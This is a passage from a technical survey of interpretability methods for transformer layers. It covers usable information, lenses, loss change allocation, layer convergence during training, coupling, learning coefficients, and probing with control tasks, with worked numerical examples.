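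The score of Tzach and colleagues' classifier can rise with depth without violating the inequality because the classifier only multiplies one token's vector by a matrix. Someone with unlimited computing power could run the six blocks on the embeddings and get the same 0.31 that the classifier reaches at the end. Attention helps the classifier by bringing information from other tokens into the vector, which the inequality allows because it concerns all the vectors together. The blocks also rearrange what a vector already contains so that a matrix can pick out the answer.

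Xu and colleagues gave this idea a formal definition in 2020 under the name usable information. First choose a class of readers $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers. A reader $f$ gives a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Usable information is the reduction in the lowest achievable loss when the readers may see the vector:

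$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_l \to Y) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(Y)\right] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(Y \mid h_l)\right]$$

The reader in the first term gets no input, so it can only learn how common each answer is. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, the result equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller class, the result can rise from layer to layer.

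Suppose block 1 adds two clues about a hidden verb to the vector, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The verb is "is" if the clues are equal and "are" if they differ. A linear classifier can't use the clues, because neither clue alone predicts the verb and a weighted sum can't test whether they match. It does best by giving both verbs a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit with or without the vector. Block 2 then multiplies the clues and writes the product, which is +1 for "is" and −1 for "are". A linear classifier can now get its loss arbitrarily close to zero.

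| Reader | Usable after block 1 | Usable after block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Any reader | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The same example shows why a block's gain in APT does not measure the block's own learning. Block 2 shows all the gain, but it would have had no clues to multiply without block 1. Training adjusted all the blocks together to improve the final prediction, and did not require block 1 to make the answer readable by a linear classifier. An early block can therefore do essential preparation and show no gain.

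Tzach and colleagues have evidence that the parts of BERT depend on each other in this way. They froze the embeddings from the more accurate 12-layer BERT and trained the six blocks of BERT-6 on top. The average APT was significantly lower than when they trained everything together.

Anyone who trains such classifiers can report usable information as well as accuracy, since the classifier's loss on new text gives the second term. This estimate is usually too low, because training may not find the best classifier. A single-layer classifier for BERT-6 has about 23 million weights (768 × 30,522) to learn, and many rare tokens provide very few examples.

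### Which words the classifier confuses

A rising score doesn't show what the later blocks improve. Tzach and colleagues therefore recorded the mistakes in a confusion matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ counts how often the classifier answered $j$ when the selected token was $i$. They divided each row by its diagonal entry, the number of correct answers, and kept values above 0.05. Two tokens are linked if each passes this threshold in the other's row, and a cluster contains all tokens connected by a chain of links.

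In a BERT-6 trained on all of Wikipedia, most tokens have no links. The study reports 20,460 clusters of one token, 748 pairs and a few large groups, the largest with 140 members. One cluster contains compass directions and another numbers below 25. The twelve months share a cluster with "can", which is linked to them through "may".

The clusters group words that can replace each other in a sentence, even if their meanings differ. For example, "small" is most often confused with "large". By cosine similarity, the nearest neighbours of "electricity" in BERT-6's embeddings are "electrical" and "electrified", but the classifier's most frequent mistakes for it include "energy" and "heat", which could replace it in a sentence.

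The method can also link words that have little in common, such as "designed" and "founded", because meaning may drift along a chain. For rare tokens the threshold is very low: if the classifier recovered a token fewer than 20 times, a single mistake is enough to pass it. Requiring both rows to agree removes some of these accidental links.

Tzach and colleagues argue that the clusters become sharper with depth. In the model trained on 90,000 paragraphs, the number of single-token clusters rises from 13,216 after block 2 to 16,523 after block 6. But they exclude any token that the classifier mistakes for one particular other token more often than it recovers the correct one, and more tokens pass this filter after block 6. Their cluster sizes add up to about 15,400 tokens after block 2 and 19,300 after block 6. Single-token clusters hold 86% of these tokens at both depths, so the count rises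 because the classifier recovers more tokens, not because there are fewer links between them.

The contents of the clusters are better evidence for sharpening. After block 2, "can" links "would" to the months, and a cluster of American first names also contains French, German and Spanish ones. These are selected examples, but unlike a norm or a cosine, they show what kind of distinction a later block makes easier to read.

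### Why the scores of attention heads don't add up

In *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, Rosner and colleagues trained one classifier on all 12 heads of the sixth block together. To score the heads, they set the classifier's inputs from some of them to zero and tested which tokens it could still recover. They scored only masked tokens, so copying the input could not help.

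Their published APT averages leave out tokens that the classifier never recovered, and a classifier with one head recovers far fewer tokens than a classifier with twelve. Multiplying each average by its number of tokens and dividing by all 28,273 tokens in the test data puts the rows on the same scale:

| Heads kept | Tokens recovered at least once | Average APT over those tokens | Average APT over all 28,273 |
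|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,507 | 0.043 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 9,867 | 0.093 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 18,061 | 0.209 | 0.134 |
| 12 | 23,188 | 0.365 | 0.299 |

The published averages suggest that twelve heads score 8.5 times as high as one, which is less than twelve separate contributions would give. On the common scale, they score about 56 times as high. If the heads' scores added up, twelve would total only 0.064 on that scale.

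The published scale is even more misleading for single entries of a head's output. A single entry recovers an average of 3.7 different tokens, and its APT over those few is 0.405, higher than the whole layer's 0.365. Over all the tokens, its APT is about 0.00005.

The heads do better together partly because the classifier picks the word with the highest total score. Suppose the correct word is "bank", and two heads contribute these scores:

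| | bank | road | shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Head B | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Heads can each give the wrong answer alone, and so score zero accuracy, even when their sum gives the right answer. In Rosner and colleagues' experiment, the twelve heads tested separately recovered 13,243 different tokens between them, and all twelve together recovered 23,188. At least 9,945 tokens needed a combination of heads.

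The experiment probably underestimates what each head carries, because the classifier learned its weights with all heads present. If two heads carry the same information, training may spread the weight over both, so that neither gives a strong enough signal alone. The classifier also has two layers, and silencing eleven heads gives the second layer values unlike those it was trained on. Researchers would have to train a separate classifier on one head's 64 output numbers to find out what they contain, and remove the head from the model itself to measure how much the model depends on it.

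Rosner and colleagues describe the division of tokens among heads as spontaneous symmetry breaking, the physicists' term for identical parts taking on different roles. The differences arise from the heads' random starting weights, since nothing in training assigns tokens to heads. Koresh and colleagues had reported that heads in their image transformer specialise in subsets of the categories. BERT-6 also shows evidence of specialisation, but it is coarse because a token is added to a head's list even if the head recovers it only once.

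A trained classifier has an advantage over the dot products between head outputs because its weights can undo any invertible matrix applied to a head's outputs. Its scores should therefore come close to passing the invariance test, although penalties on large weights can change the scores slightly.

### When layers write in the vocabulary's coordinates

The logit lens is a poor measure of how much a middle layer has worked out, but it can show where the model begins to produce its answer in the form that the unembedding decodes. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained nine 12-layer GPT-2-type models, five of which were usable. He passed the output of each attention part and MLP through the final normalisation and the unembedding, then measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final scores. An angle of 90 degrees means the output does nothing to favour the final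 prediction.

The angle between the attention outputs and the final scores stayed between 75 and 96 degrees in every layer. For the MLP outputs, the angle stayed near 85 degrees through most of the model and fell only in the last four layers, to about 55 degrees. Unrelated vectors with this many entries are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the late drop is the informative part of the curve.

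Oskin argues that the distance from the vocabulary's coordinates protects the prediction. Attention averages vectors from different tokens, which would blur together any predictions those vectors carried. He tested this by rotating the value vectors 10 degrees towards the vocabulary's coordinates, which increased prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size did. When each token kept its own rotated value, without averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05. This is good evidence about attention in small models, but it doesn't directly explain why the MLPs, which do no averaging, also write at such large angles.

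In a later paper, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), Oskin measured how much of an added vector's direction survives to the end of the model. A vector added before the second layer keeps about 10% of its direction, and one added in the last third keeps up to 80%. The unembedding is therefore an unreliable guide to what an early layer passes on. When Oskin used the unembedding to estimate what one component in the middle of the model supplies to another, the estimates had a correlation of −0.02 with the real effect. Reading both components in the coordinates of the receiving layer raised the correlation to 0.28.

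### When predictions settle

Applying a lens at every layer also shows when the final prediction first appears. In Oskin's 12-layer models, the logit lens ranks the final token first from layer 9.2 onward on average, and for 39% of positions it does so only at the last layer. With a tuned lens, the answer tends to appear sooner. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* examines a text in which the model must produce "worst" as the opposite of "best". The logit lens shows the relevant processing only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows it six layers earlier.

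Researchers also define settling differently. Oskin requires the final token to reach first place and stay there, whereas Gupta and colleagues mainly record when it first gets there. If a token leads at layer 3, loses the lead and regains it for good at layer 9, it settles at layer 9 by Oskin's definition and at layer 3 by Gupta's. In *LayerLens*, a master's project, Rathi (2026) looks for the first layer from which the correct token keeps the same rank for five layers, whatever that rank is. By that measure, the easiest and hardest parts of speech are 5.9 layers apart.

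Gupta and colleagues find a larger gap with the tuned lens. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, words such as "the" and "a" first become the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. In a three-token answer such as "New York City", "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. In Pythia, the first token of such answers becomes the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

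They describe the models as guessing first and refining later. At Pythia's first layer, the top prediction is one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the final layer. About 80% of these early predictions later change. To check whether the lens caused the pattern, they trained a version of the lens that updated the most common token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the predictions at early layers.

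The model's apparent early guess may still come from the lens. A tuned lens that could read nothing from a layer would do best by always giving the model's average probabilities, so its top prediction would always be the same very common word. It would then agree with the model at layer 1 whenever the final prediction was that word. This can explain part of the early settling of "the" without any processing by the model. A fairer test would count a word as settled only when its probability is well above the average that the lens gives it at that layer.

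One of their experiments changes the model and doesn't depend on a lens. They gave Pythia a question with the options A to D, and replaced the stream at the answer position with the stream from another question, whose answer was "positive" or "negative". Pythia still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranks all the valid options at the top, so in this case the lens correctly located the change in the model's answers.

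Later layers aren't necessarily redundant when a token already ranks first at an early layer. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. A layer may also be writing information needed at later token positions.

Training can also change the layer at which predictions settle. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu applied the final classifier to every layer during training and minimised the average loss across layers. Predictions then settled earlier, so late settling in a model trained the usual way does not prove that the task needs that many layers.

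Oskin tried a stricter version, which pushed the scores at every layer to point in the same direction as the final ones. Six of the fifteen models he started this way were usable, and these predicted text almost as well as the ordinary models. But their MLPs added an average of 9,103 to the score of the correct answer, compared with 255 in the ordinary models, and their attention subtracted 8,113. The lens would show an answer from the first layers, even though the MLP and attention in each layer mostly cancelled each other out.

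## Measuring each layer's learning during training

To study how a layer learns during training, researchers either track the weights from step to step or save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and measure the same layer in each copy. A finished model shows only the result of training. If two blocks end with the same gain in accuracy per token, for example, one could have reached it in the first tenth of training and the other in the last.

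### Dividing the fall in loss among layers

Training lowers the loss, the model's average prediction error. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide each change in the loss among the weights that moved. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, so the gradient times the weight's movement approximates its share. Adding the shares of all the weights in a layer gives the layer's loss change allocation at step $t$:

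$$A_{t,l} = \sum_{i \in l} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,(\theta_{t+1,i} - \theta_{t,i}), \qquad \sum_l A_{t,l} \approx L(\theta_{t+1}) - L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ contains all the weights at step $t$, and $L$ is the loss on the whole training set. Suppose a model has three layers with one weight each:

| Layer | Gradient | Change in weight | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.07 |
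| 2 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.02 |

The loss falls by 0.10, but layer 3 moves in the wrong direction and makes the fall 0.02 smaller. This can happen because each training step uses a small batch of examples, which may move the layer in a direction that is wrong for the full training set, or because momentum (the influence of earlier steps) carries a weight too far.

The formula is inaccurate when the loss curves. If the loss is $w^2$ and a step takes $w$ from 1 to −1, the gradient is 2 and the movement is −2, so the formula gives a fall of 4, although the loss is 1 before and after. Lan and colleagues therefore average the gradient at the start, middle and end of each step, with weights of 1, 4 and 1. In the example the average is (2 + 0 − 2)/6 = 0, so the formula correctly gives no change in loss. In their experiments the simple formula overstated the total fall in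 loss by 75% to 4,250%, while the corrected one was off by at most 0.27%. The correction takes a lot of computation because it needs several gradients over the whole training set at every step.

Allocations do well on the invariance test. If a value matrix is twice as large throughout training and the output projection is half as large, the value matrix's gradients halve and its movements double, so its allocation stays the same. This holds only if training follows the same path with or without this rescaling, and Kim's rescaling experiment suggests that it usually wouldn't.

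Lan and colleagues trained small image networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In a 20-layer network with skip connections, only 50.7% of the weights helped lower the loss in an average step. The first and last layers raised the loss in total over ten training runs, so they moved on average against the training gradient. Freezing the last layer at its random starting weights lowered the final loss. Freezing the first layer brought no improvement, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less.

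They attribute this to the last layer reacting too late. With the momentum they used, an update relies on information that is nine steps old on average. When they shortened this delay for the last layer alone, the layer went from raising the loss to lowering it, and its allocation changed almost in proportion to the delay. The other layers did worse, and the neighbouring ones ended up raising the loss. In the two simplest digit networks, however, every layer lowered the loss.

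Lan and colleagues did not test transformers. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) applies the method to translation and presents it with the simple formula, so any totals calculated with that formula need checking against the actual fall in loss.

### Why layers trained together share the credit

An allocation gives a layer credit only when its weights change, so a frozen layer gets zero even if the model relies on it heavily. The amount of credit also depends on when the other layers' weights change. For example, a model might have two layers with one weight each, $a$ and $b$. It predicts $ab$, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is $(1 - ab)^2$. Training raises both weights from 0.1 to 1, and the loss falls from 0.98 to 0.

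| Order of movement | Credit to layer 1 | Credit to layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 moves first | −0.17 | −0.81 |
| Layer 2 moves first | −0.81 | −0.17 |
| Both move together | −0.49 | −0.49 |

All three paths start and end with the same weights, so measuring the finished model cannot distinguish them. The layer that moves last gets most of the credit because its movement has a larger effect once the other weight is large. None of the three divisions is wrong, because the two layers lowered the loss jointly and each division describes how that happened along one path.

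The same problem arises within a layer. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads all focus on the most important positions at first, then specialise in different patterns. In a simplified mathematical model, one head diverges from the others to learn a new pattern, and the others compensate. A change in the other heads is then partly a response to what the first head learned.

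### Which layers settle first

To measure a layer's convergence, researchers run the same inputs through a checkpoint and the final model, then compare the layer's vectors in the two, often with CKA. The score at the last checkpoint is always 1, so how early the score gets close to 1 is more informative.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) reported in *SVCCA*, an influential early study of image networks, that layers settle from the bottom up, except for the very top ones. Their similarity measure keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variance in each set of vectors, finds the linear maps under which the two sets correlate most strongly, and averages the correlations. Unlike CKA, it is mostly unaffected by stretching. They also froze the layers one by one from the bottom up during training, which saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

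However, being able to freeze a layer without harming performance doesn't prove that the layer has finished learning. Lan and colleagues could do this to the first layer of their network before it had learned anything, because the other layers adapted.

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) measured how quickly layers settle during training in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the attention and MLP outputs, before they are added to the residual stream, with the same outputs at the end of training. Earlier layers settled faster at every model size. After 20% of training, the average CKA with the final state in the largest model was 0.8 for the MLP and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest.

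*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) found a similar order with a different measure, in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. It describes each layer by a dictionary of vectors taken from particular tokens in particular prompts, and scores two dictionaries by their overlap, as retention does with lists of neighbours. The first two layers matched their final dictionaries completely during the last third of training. The other layers did not match theirs until the end, and the later the layer, the lower its similarity at the second-to-last checkpoint.

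The two studies therefore agree on the order but not on whether most layers settle early. Model size could explain part of the difference. The measures also differ in sensitivity. A small change in the vectors can replace a dictionary entry but barely affects CKA, which depends mostly on the strongest directions.

The order in which layers appear to settle is partly an artifact of the measurement, because a layer's output depends on its input as well as its weights. Layer 5 could have its final weights after 10% of training and still look unsettled because layers 1 to 4 keep changing its input. To separate the two effects, researchers could take the input that layer 5 receives in the final model, run it through the layer 5 weights from each checkpoint, and compare the outputs with the final model's. Any remaining difference would come from layer 5's own weights.

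Random drift can look like convergence, just as a residual stream built from unrelated contributions grows more like its final version with depth. If a vector starts at zero and drifts in unrelated steps of equal length, then after a fifth of the steps its cosine with its final position is about 0.45. CKA would follow a different curve, so a study should simulate drift and score it with the same measure it uses on the model. It should also report the score at step 0 as an untrained baseline. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models had an average CKA of 0.86 with one another, compared with 0.61 for trained models.

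Researchers disagree about why lower layers settle first. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes it to flatter minima, which make the lower layers' gradients more stable. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that these layers may have reached a good state or stopped changing because gradients no longer reach them. A convergence curve would look the same in both cases.

### Evidence for other orders

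Other measures order the layers differently. Skean and colleagues found that Pythia's earliest layers changed little after the initial phase of training, while the middle layers changed most. For example, prompt entropy in the middle layers kept falling, though this could partly reflect the growth of the first token's oversized vector.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared the attention weights of individual heads in Pythia 1.4B with a pattern predicted from the leading terms of the gradient. The weights in layer 2 approached this pattern more slowly than those in layers 13 and 24, the other two layers examined. The heads in layer 13 specialised fastest.

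Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, reports a change that runs from the top layers down. He trained six small transformers on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and multiplication, and calculated an effective number of directions for each layer's vectors. This number collapsed in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered. The collapse was strongest in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of task and model that he examined. This is compatible with the convergence studies, since an upper layer can change first and still settle last.

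Billa also proposes the collapse as an early sign that a model is about to learn a task. The collapse came before learning in every hard case, but he sorted tasks into easy and hard by when the models learned them, and the hard ones took thousands of steps. Anything that happens in the first 1,000 steps, including the end of the learning rate's warm-up, would also come before learning in every hard case. His probes are better evidence of hidden progress because they could recover the right answer from a layer's vectors before the model produced it, mainly in the deep layers.

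### Coupling between layers

As training proceeds, layers also begin to respond to similar directions. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, measure this with the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how a layer's contribution responds to small changes in its input. They split each Jacobian $J$ into input directions $V$, strengths $S$ and output directions $U$, so that $J = USV^\top$. They then express one layer's Jacobian in the directions of another layer, marked with a prime:

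$$A = U'^\top J V', \qquad \text{mis-coupling} = \frac{\|A - \text{Diag}(A)\|}{\|A\|}$$

$\text{Diag}(A)$ keeps only the diagonal entries, and the norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose a layer triples any change in the first entry of its input and preserves any change in the second. If the other layer has the same directions, $A$ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so mis-coupling is 0. If the other layer's directions are rotated by 45 degrees, $A$ has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries of size 1, so mis-coupling is √2/√10 ≈ 0.45.

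Aubry and colleagues examined 38 language models (24 base and 14 fine-tuned). They found coupling between layers in trained models but not in untrained ones. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling grew throughout training and was strongest between neighbouring layers.

Among the base models, average coupling accounted for 75% of the variation in benchmark scores, more than the number of parameters, depth or vector width did. This doesn't show that coupling improves a model, because coupling and accuracy both rise during training, so models trained on more text could score higher on both. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 64 image transformers of identical design, which were trained with different amounts of weight decay and different rates of skipping layers at random. Among models with the same skipping rate, those with more coupling were more accurate.

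They also found that a token's path through the layers becomes straighter with training. To score straightness, they scaled each step to length 1, added the steps, and divided the number of layers by the length of the sum. A straight path scores 1, and unrelated steps in a model with $L$ layers score about $\sqrt{L}$. The average score fell from 6.54 before training to 4.25 afterwards. A 43-layer model would score about 6.5 with unrelated steps, and an average cosine of only 0.03 between steps would lower this to 4.25. Training therefore seems to align the layers' contributions only slightly.

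Coupling is a property of a pair of layers, so it can't measure how much either one has learned. For example, a layer that duplicated its neighbour would be perfectly coupled to it.

### Structure that appears and then fades

A measurement of the finished model can also miss what a layer learned and later lost. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on invented languages whose inputs were related in known ways. In the simplest language, an input such as "768, dark red, small circle" has the single correct answer "red circle". This language has 800 inputs and eight answers, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes.

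Theory predicts that with enough training, inputs with the same answer end up with the same vector, and inputs with different answers end up equally far apart. "Red circle" would then be no closer to "red square" than to "blue star". The researchers compared the table of dot products between last-layer vectors with two reference tables. One counts the colours and shapes that two inputs share, so its entries are 0, 1 or 2. The other has a 1 where two inputs have the same answer and a 0 where they don't.

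Early in training, the vectors matched the table of shared colours and shapes best, although nothing in the training task rewarded this similarity. Later they matched that table less well and moved closer to the table based on answers alone, especially in larger models. In the largest model, the early structure was clear at epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and the later structure was dominant by epoch 10,000.

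The two reference tables overlap, because inputs with the same answer also share a colour and a shape. With eight equally common answers, the correlation between the tables is about 0.71. A model that no longer represented "red circle" and "red square" as at all similar would therefore still seem to match the first table fairly well. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by removing all pairs with the same answer, and the early structure remained.

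The shift also varied by layer. Structure based on answers was generally strongest near the output, while structure based on shared colours and shapes could remain in earlier and middle layers. The last layer of a finished model may therefore show little about the similarities the model learned earlier in training. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, because they usually see most of their text only a few times and may never reach the later stage.

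### How tightly the loss constrains a head or layer

The local learning coefficient describes how much freedom the weights have around a trained solution. Consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than the model's own. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume $V$ of this region shrinks too, roughly according to

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If the loss rises as $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller makes the region a hundred times smaller, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss rises as $w_1^2$ and doesn't depend on $w_2$, the region becomes only ten times smaller, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, describe a larger coefficient as a narrower basin and a more complex model. In practice, researchers estimate it by taking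 many small, noisy steps around the solution and averaging how much the loss rises.

The coefficient can be restricted to one head or layer by varying only its weights and holding all the others fixed. The result shows how precisely the loss constrains those weights, given the rest of the model. These restricted values don't add up to the value for the whole model. In the two-layer example with loss $(1 - ab)^2$, the solution $a = b = 1$ has a coefficient of 0.5, because one weight can grow while the other shrinks. The coefficient for $a$ with $b$ fixed is also 0.5, as is the coefficient for $b$ with $a$ fixed, so the restricted values total 1, twice the value for the whole model.

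A higher coefficient does not mean that a model has learned more. Urdshals and Urdshals trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. The coefficient for the whole model rose quickly as the model learned to sort, then stayed level while the heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. When the heads divided the range between them, the coefficient fell even though the loss improved further. The heads divided the range even without weight decay. In Billa's smallest model, the coefficient gave no sign that the model was about to learn a task.

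### Choosing checkpoints and repeating the training

Researchers can put a layer's weights from an earlier checkpoint into the final model and measure how much performance drops. Lan and colleagues cite a study in which some layers could be reset even to their initial weights without harm, while others could not. The test shows which changes the final model depends on, though it combines weights that were never used together in training.

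The spacing of checkpoints determines which changes are visible. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, with 11 before step 1,000 and the rest at intervals of 1,000 steps. A study that used only every ten-thousandth step would miss the whole collapse that Billa describes. Even checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are too widely spaced for loss change allocation. A straight line between two checkpoints gives the correct total change in loss, but may divide it among the layers differently from the path that training took.

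A convergence study sometimes has to choose which end point to compare earlier checkpoints with. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI published 267 checkpoints for a 16-layer OLMo 2 model, whose final version is an average of several models from the last stage of training. Training never passed through that average, so it is not the only possible end point.

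Training a model several times with different random seeds shows whether a layer's pattern recurs or appears in only one run. The seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data. If each layer's total allocation were equally likely to be positive or negative in each run, a given layer would have the same sign in all three of three runs 25% of the time. In a model with 32 layers, about eight would do so by chance. With ten runs, the probability falls to 0.2% per layer.

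A model that approaches its own final state also doesn't necessarily approach the state other runs reach. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) found that agreement between the predictions of models trained with different seeds rises sharply early in training but does not keep rising steadily. For infrequent content words, agreement may even be lower at the end of training than before it.

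Training with more seeds can't replace testing more kinds of model, because a trend can reverse from one kind to another. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) tracked several measures of how layers encode concepts. These measures were positively associated with training time at every sampled layer of the Pythia models, but two of them were negatively associated with it at every sampled layer of EuroBERT-210M.

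## Linking a measurement to what the layer represents

Suppose the residual stream is (3,4,0) and a layer adds either (0,0,1) or (−0.8,0.6,0). Both contributions have length 1 and are at right angles to the stream, so they agree on every measure of size and direction relative to it:

| Contribution | New stream | Relative norm | Cosine with the stream | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1) | (3,4,1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
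| (−0.8,0.6,0) | (2.2,4.6,0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |

If the three entries stand for singular, plural and past tense, then (0,0,1) marks the past tense, while (−0.8,0.6,0) weakens "singular" and strengthens "plural". Both contributions have the same length and make the same angle with the stream, so no formula that uses only that angle and the lengths of the stream and the contribution can tell them apart. To say what a contribution represents, researchers need a direction whose meaning they know from another source.

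### Probes and control tasks

A probe's labels come from text in which people have marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on. But high accuracy may come more from the probe than from the layer. If a vector still identifies its word, a probe with enough capacity can memorise that "river" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this capacity with a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. Knowing grammar doesn't help here, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are their results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo:

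| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 numbers | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 numbers | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at parts of speech, but the large one can learn almost any list of words.

Ranking two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer has slightly lower accuracy (96.6) but higher selectivity (31.4) than the first, so its control accuracy is 65.2. Nearly all of the difference in selectivity therefore comes from the control task. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, but that doesn't prove that the layer represents parts of speech better.

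The control task is open to criticism too. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for such a task is pure memorisation, so it poorly imitates a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that trains a prompt for the model instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.5% on random tags and therefore ranked last on selectivity among the probes compared, but the paper's other evidence supported the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. A complicated probe then requires extra bits, and the result depends less on how researchers tune the probe.

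Control tasks can still prevent serious mistakes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which researchers add to a model's residual stream to steer it towards a task, such as naming an object's colour. For that task, a non-linear probe ranked the right answer in its top ten at least 82% of the time in all six models tested, but the control probe did as well or better in every model. For country capitals in one Llama model, the real probe scored 40% and the control only 13%, so this lower score is better evidence of what the layer represents.

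A control has to test for the particular shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether copying a vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will correct that run's answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position, so that only position still predicts the label. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

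Selectivity values from different tasks are not comparable. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity during training, and in some of its tasks the test words never occur in the training data. In those tasks, memorisation does worse than always guessing the average, so the control score is negative and selectivity exceeds the probe's own score. In two syntactic tasks, selectivity was negative because a word's identity was easier to recover than its place in the sentence.

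*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the layer encodes the property. That inference is too strong, because a control task rules out memorisation but not the possibility that the probe is using a related property. For example, a selective probe for plural nouns might be detecting a final "s" instead of plurality.

### Information that is present but unused

Suppose one entry of a layer's vectors gives the tense of a verb, and every later matrix multiplies that entry by zero. A probe would recover the tense perfectly, although the entry has no effect on the model's output. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites two studies from 2021 on this problem. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes can recover properties the model's task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues removed information that a probe could recover and measured the effect on the model's behaviour.

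*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what probes could recover and what affected the model's answer in image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors of image patches that contain objects changed the answer, although probes could barely recover the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately, but replacing the vectors did not change the answer.

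Both results have fairly ordinary explanations. A patch vector in the middle layers may record only that its patch contains an object, with the model adding up these records later, so researchers who probe it for the total are testing for the wrong property. If the model takes its answer from the classification token, patch vectors at the final layer have little or no way left to affect that answer. The experiment shows that a probe's score depends on which property researchers test for, and that a vector's influence depends on which later computations can still use it.

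A property can also be readable in many layers even if intervening on it is effective in only a few. In Chameleon-7B, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a direction that separates spatial problems from logical ones across layers 0 to 15. Intervening along this direction had its largest effect at layer 5, which the probe alone could not identify. Larger probes separated the two kinds of problem at any depth because spatial problems use words like "left" and logical problems use words like "True".

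### Writing a vector as a sum of features

Probes can find only properties that someone has thought of labelling. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each of a layer's vectors as a sum of a few features from a long list:

$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + e$$

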